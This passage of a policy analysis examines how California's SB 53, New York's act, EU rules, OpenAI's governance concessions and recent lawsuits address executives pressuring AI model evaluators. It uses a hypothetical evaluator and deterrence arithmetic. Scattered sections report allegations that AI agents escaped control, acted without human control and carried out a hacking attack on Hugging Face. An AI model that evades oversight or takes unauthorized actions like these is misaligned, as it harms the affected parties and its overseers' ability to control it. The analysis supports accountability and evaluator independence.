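SB 53 protects Anton better after he has reported a danger than while he is being pressured. It forbids retaliation against employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model that escapes control and kills someone. Anton clearly qualifies, but Ruth's engineers probably don't. An older California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protection, so it doesn't cover most embedded assessors.

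Anton may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over him, or another risk employee who can investigate or correct the problem. He needs reasonable cause to believe his information shows either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers.

If the vice-president's call changed nothing, it may not reveal a danger or a violation, so SB 53 may not protect Anton's report about it. He is much more likely to be protected if he reports that the company is about to publish a false result. The list of people he may tell doesn't include outside evaluators or journalists, so an employee who takes a problem to METR can't rely on this part of the law.

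A report that does qualify gives the employee strong protection. Suppose Anton reports a false summary in March and the company dismisses him in May. He has to show that his report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then meet a much harder standard, showing by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons. While the case continues, a judge can order temporary relief and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten his colleagues into silence. The order stays in force during an appeal. If Anton wins, the judge may make the company pay his lawyers. A contact log could help either side because it would show what people knew and when.

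Large developers must also give these employees a way to report problems anonymously inside the company, and monthly updates on what the company is doing about them. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If one of them is accused in a report, SB 53 allows the company to withhold it from that person but doesn't require it to.

From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual anonymized summary of the employee reports his office has reviewed. The summary may provide the first official figure for how often a developer's risk staff take a concern to the state, but it won't show how often executives pressure evaluators.

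### New York and the auditors' bills

New York copied much of California's law. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced an earlier version of the RAISE Act, a large developer must publish a framework, follow it and avoid false statements. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. People harmed by a violation can't sue under the act. The penalties take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), so New York can't have enforced them yet.

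The New York act is stricter than California's in places. It requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, and it gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. But its sections on developers' duties and violations don't include a protection for risk staff like California's. An evaluator in New York who loses her job after refusing to change a finding would have to rely on general employment law.

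The act also leaves a developer free to argue that someone else was responsible for a disaster. In principle, the developer could blame an outside evaluator who had passed the model. This gives outside evaluators their own reason to resist pressure, or perhaps to avoid the work.

Other state measures, including Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the independence of outside auditors. Such rules could help Anton in his second career, when he tests models for an independent group and wants the developer to hire it again. They would do little for his former colleagues, whose pay and promotion still depend on the company.

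### The European Union's larger fines

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models for intentional or negligent breaches. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. As in the American statutes, the company is liable, not the executive.

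The rules closest to Anton's problem are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The chapter lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including the absence of retaliation and staff with enough independence and suitable incentives to assess risks without bias.

This is the closest any of these texts comes to a rule against pressure, but it describes a culture and doesn't create an offence. The Commission is unlikely to fine a company over one remark on the phone. It would have a better case if a signatory had tied its evaluators' bonuses to launch dates, because that would be a standing, documented arrangement. A company that left the Code could show compliance with the AI Act in another way, and the Commission would then have to rely on the act's more general duties to assess and reduce risks.

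The Commission can also fine a provider for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If pressure changed a finding and the company sent the changed version to the Commission, the Commission would only have to show that the information was wrong and that the company was at least negligent, which is easier than proving what the vice-president intended.

EU whistleblower law covers reports about breaches of the AI Act and, unlike SB 53, protects contractors. The Commission is not known to have fined a developer of general-purpose models yet, so companies cannot be sure how strictly it will interpret the Code.

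### What OpenAI's directors may consider

OpenAI has further obligations because in 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to change its corporate structure in return for 20 concessions. According to Not For Private Gain, the most important is that OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

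At the invented company, the chief executive could weigh the 50 million dollars when she chose between two acceptable ways to launch. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore that sum if the choice counted as a safety decision, so an executive seeking their approval for a launch could not properly argue that a delay would be expensive.

She could still argue that the mission requires the launch. OpenAI has long maintained that releasing AI broadly makes it safer. Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki have written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Many people at OpenAI surely believe this. But a director who cared mainly about revenue could defend a vote to launch with the same argument, and it would be very hard to show whether the mission or revenue was his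 real reason.

The concession also binds directors, not the managers who deal with evaluators every day. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which decisions count as matters of safety and security. If it treats test length as part of the product schedule, executives could give evaluators one week instead of four without the concession applying.

Not For Private Gain questions whether the nonprofit that controls OpenAI has the means to enforce the arrangement. The Safety and Security Committee consists of part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff, although the company must provide the people and money the nonprofit reasonably needs. In September, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October to name a second nonprofit director who was not on the company's board. The two directors it had recently added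 to both boards run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

The campaign considers the whole restructuring a loss for the public and acknowledges that much of the relevant information is private. Its point about staffing is still persuasive, because part-time directors already depend heavily on what executives tell them.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53.

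The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it kept strict control. It also alleges that the company broke its internal policies and kept experimenting despite evidence that the safeguards were too weak. According to the state, the attack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The state also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

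Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and fix the behaviour, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

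The opening of the complaint doesn't allege that anyone pressured an evaluator. But to prove its claim about culture, the state will need evidence of how people at OpenAI settled arguments about safety. The reported emails in which executives answered a warning about monitoring by citing the release schedule would help the state, while records of evaluators getting more time when they asked for it would help OpenAI.

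The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. Bonta's office subpoenaed the company in September as part of a wider inquiry into its security incidents (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Pusateri said at the time that OpenAI looked forward to providing information (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded with published material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively and will continue to do so.

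### Other lawsuits, including one against Altman

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair-competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) follows reports that several of these companies were investigating incidents in which their models had acted without human control. The groups are asking for a court order rather than money.

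Their case is a way around the rule that only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. It may be difficult, because private parties suing under the unfair-competition law generally have to show that they themselves lost money or property. If the case succeeds, a judge could order a developer to change how it tests its models, and an advocacy group would watch whether it complied.

Florida went further in June 2026, when its Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI, and Sam Altman personally, over ChatGPT. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the defendants concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings. The allegation of suppressed warnings comes closer to pressure on evaluators than any other official allegation against a developer, although a company can suppress a warning by ignoring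 it, without threatening the person who gave it.

Florida's suit against OpenAI has ten counts, and the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and the return of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). A single $10,000 penalty is very little to OpenAI, but the total could be large if a state counted each misled customer as a violation. Responding in October to suits over ChatGPT from at least eight states, OpenAI said it had built in protections for children and would continue to improve the model.

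Florida later asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Stopping work would cost the company far more than any fine in these statutes, so a judge would probably want strong evidence of imminent danger before granting the order.

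### The White House accord and Congress

On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. CBS News reports that the document describes itself as a "joint commitment" and a "statement of principles", under which the companies will voluntarily hold themselves to "robust internal controls". A company that let a vice-president threaten its evaluators might well violate the spirit of that commitment, but it would face no penalty under the accord.

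If a company cites the accord as proof that its evaluators are independent when they aren't, a state could still use that claim against the company. SB 53 forbids false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and California's case against OpenAI rests partly on public assurances that the state considers misleading.

The federal government may also weaken the state laws. In 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety. The order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it. Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI. He also joined attorneys general from both parties in asking Congress to regulate the largest models.

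A federal override of SB 53 would matter to Anton mainly if it removed the protection for risk staff, which is the most useful thing the law gives him. Losing the penalties would matter little, because they hardly address pressure. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, would forbid retaliation nationwide against people who report AI security weaknesses or legal violations. Like SB 53, it deals with what happens to people after they report.

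SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A contract could therefore exempt a particular project from part of the law, which is worrying if the agency wants a model by a fixed date.

### What the companies' own rules forbid

The developers' published policies mostly forbid retaliation. OpenAI lets employees report suspected breaches of its Preparedness Framework through its policy on raising concerns. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has since been replaced, promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. It also provided a way to bring complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework doesn't mention retaliation, although SB 53 forbids it.

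A ban on retaliation applies only after someone has raised a concern, and Anton hadn't raised one when the vice-president called. He was still finishing his report. Nobody was punishing him for anything he had said, so a manager applying the policy literally could conclude that the vice-president had done nothing wrong. Ordinary rules on harassment or dishonesty would probably cover shouting or lying, but they might not cover a polite remark about someone's future.

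A developer could close this gap with a one-sentence rule forbidding anyone to offer an evaluator a reward, threaten her or set her an unworkable deadline in order to affect a finding, whether or not the attempt succeeds. If the developer put that rule in the framework it publishes under SB 53, the Attorney General could seek a penalty when the company failed to comply. Few general counsels would recommend accepting that liability, so legislators may have to require the rule, which they could do with a small change to the list of subjects a framework must cover.

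No developer is known to have said publicly that it disciplined anyone for pressuring an evaluator. In its best-known recent dismissals, OpenAI fired three safety researchers over how they had handled information. Companies usually keep discipline private, so there may have been cases outsiders never heard about. But a vice-president deciding whether to pressure an evaluator has no public example of anyone being punished for it.

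### Fines and a week's head start

In September Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the figure. At that rate, one week's revenue is about $1.34 billion. If pressure on evaluators got a model out a week early, and the model added 1 per cent to that week's revenue, the company would gain about $13.4 million.

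SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million, which the company would take in every seven and a half minutes. Even if it were certain to be fined, it would still be $12.4 million better off, and the original maximum of $10 million would also have been less than its $13.4 million gain. If the state could prove only one such case in ten, the fine would have to be $134 million to cancel the gain.

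The 1 per cent is a guess, and revenue isn't profit. If half of the extra revenue goes on running the model, the gain falls to $6.7 million. But the conclusion would hold even if the guess were much too high. A $1 million fine that was certain to be imposed would cancel the gain only if early release added less than 0.075 per cent to the week's revenue. The state could also charge several violations for one launch, though at $1 million each it would need 14 to reach $13.4 million.

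The EU's maximum fine is much larger. Three per cent of $70 billion is $2.1 billion, which would outweigh the gain even if the chance of paying it were below 1 per cent. The actual maximum would be lower for a company growing this fast, because the Commission uses the previous year's turnover. The Commission would also have to find a breach of the AI Act, and it could choose to fine far less than the maximum.

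The example leaves out that a scandal could also drive away customers and good researchers. Those losses may deter a careful company more than any of these fines.

### The vice-president's own calculation

The vice-president doesn't receive the $13.4 million or pay the fine, so the company's gain doesn't explain why he would make the call. Suppose he earns a $200,000 bonus if the launch happens on time. If he pressures Anton, the chance of an on-time launch rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and his expected bonus rises from $100,000 to $160,000.

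Suppose the company cancels the bonus whenever it can prove pressure. If it can prove one case in ten, his expected bonus with pressure is still $144,000, so the call is worth making. If it can prove half of the cases, his expected bonus falls to $80,000, and he does better by leaving Anton alone. The penalty deters him once the chance of proof passes 37.5 per cent. A company with good records can therefore rely on a fairly mild punishment, which managers are more likely to use.

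The threat of dismissal deters an executive even when proof is rare. If he would lose unvested shares worth $2 million, a one-in-ten chance of dismissal is an expected loss of $200,000, as much as the whole bonus. But a company may hesitate to dismiss a successful executive over a remark he denies. If everyone expects it to hesitate, his chance of losing the shares is much lower than one in ten.

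A different approach is to void the approval if the company finds that someone pressured an evaluator, and to block the model's release until people who weren't involved have repeated the work. Suppose the pressure brought the launch forward by a week and voiding the approval would delay it by ten weeks. The company then loses on average if the chance of discovery is above one in ten, whatever a week is worth. Unlike a fine, whose size legislators have to guess, the loss from a delay automatically grows with the value of the launch.

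Voiding an approval also hurts Ruth, who did nothing wrong, and customers who have built products on the model. Anton may decide not to report the vice-president's call if he knows that reporting it will delay his colleagues by ten weeks. A shorter pause, in which another evaluator checks whether the finding changed for a good reason, would deter pressure somewhat less but make him more willing to report.

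### Who could punish a chief executive

The chief executive can discipline the vice-president, but few people can discipline her.

| Sanction | Who could impose it on her | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on the company | A court, at a state attorney general's request; the European Commission | She doesn't pay it |
| Loss of bonus | The board or its pay committee | Often small beside her shares |
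| Dismissal | The board | She may have more support than the directors, or control their seats |
| Personal liability | A court | The AI statutes don't provide for it |
| Voided approval | The board; in some cases a court or the Commission | Also harms customers and uninvolved staff |

Personal liability would address the first weakness, and Florida's case may show whether a state can impose it under ordinary consumer law. But the court will probably take years to decide, and the case concerns harm to the public, whereas a chief executive who pressured an evaluator without success might have harmed nobody. A specific offence, like the one for aircraft inspectors, would avoid that problem, though the fine would need to be much larger than $1,875.

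Most of the other sanctions depend on the board. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general require a pay committee of independent directors, and the nonprofit can remove the company's directors. These powers are weaker in practice while nearly the same people sit on the nonprofit's and the company's boards, and Altman returned soon after directors dismissed him in 2023. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes, so directors who tried to dismiss him could lose their seats first.

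A board can write a penalty for pressuring evaluators into the chief executive's contract when it appoints her, before any dispute over a launch. The contract could cancel some of her shares if an outside investigator found that she had pressured an evaluator. The directors would then be applying terms she had accepted, which is easier than inventing a punishment for someone they work with.

Directors can void an approval more easily than they can accuse a chief executive of making a threat. Even those who would never make that accusation might agree that a disputed finding needs a second look, and they can order one without deciding what she meant. OpenAI's committee has already delayed two models, reportedly without any pushback, so a delay is probably the sanction a part-time board is most likely to use.
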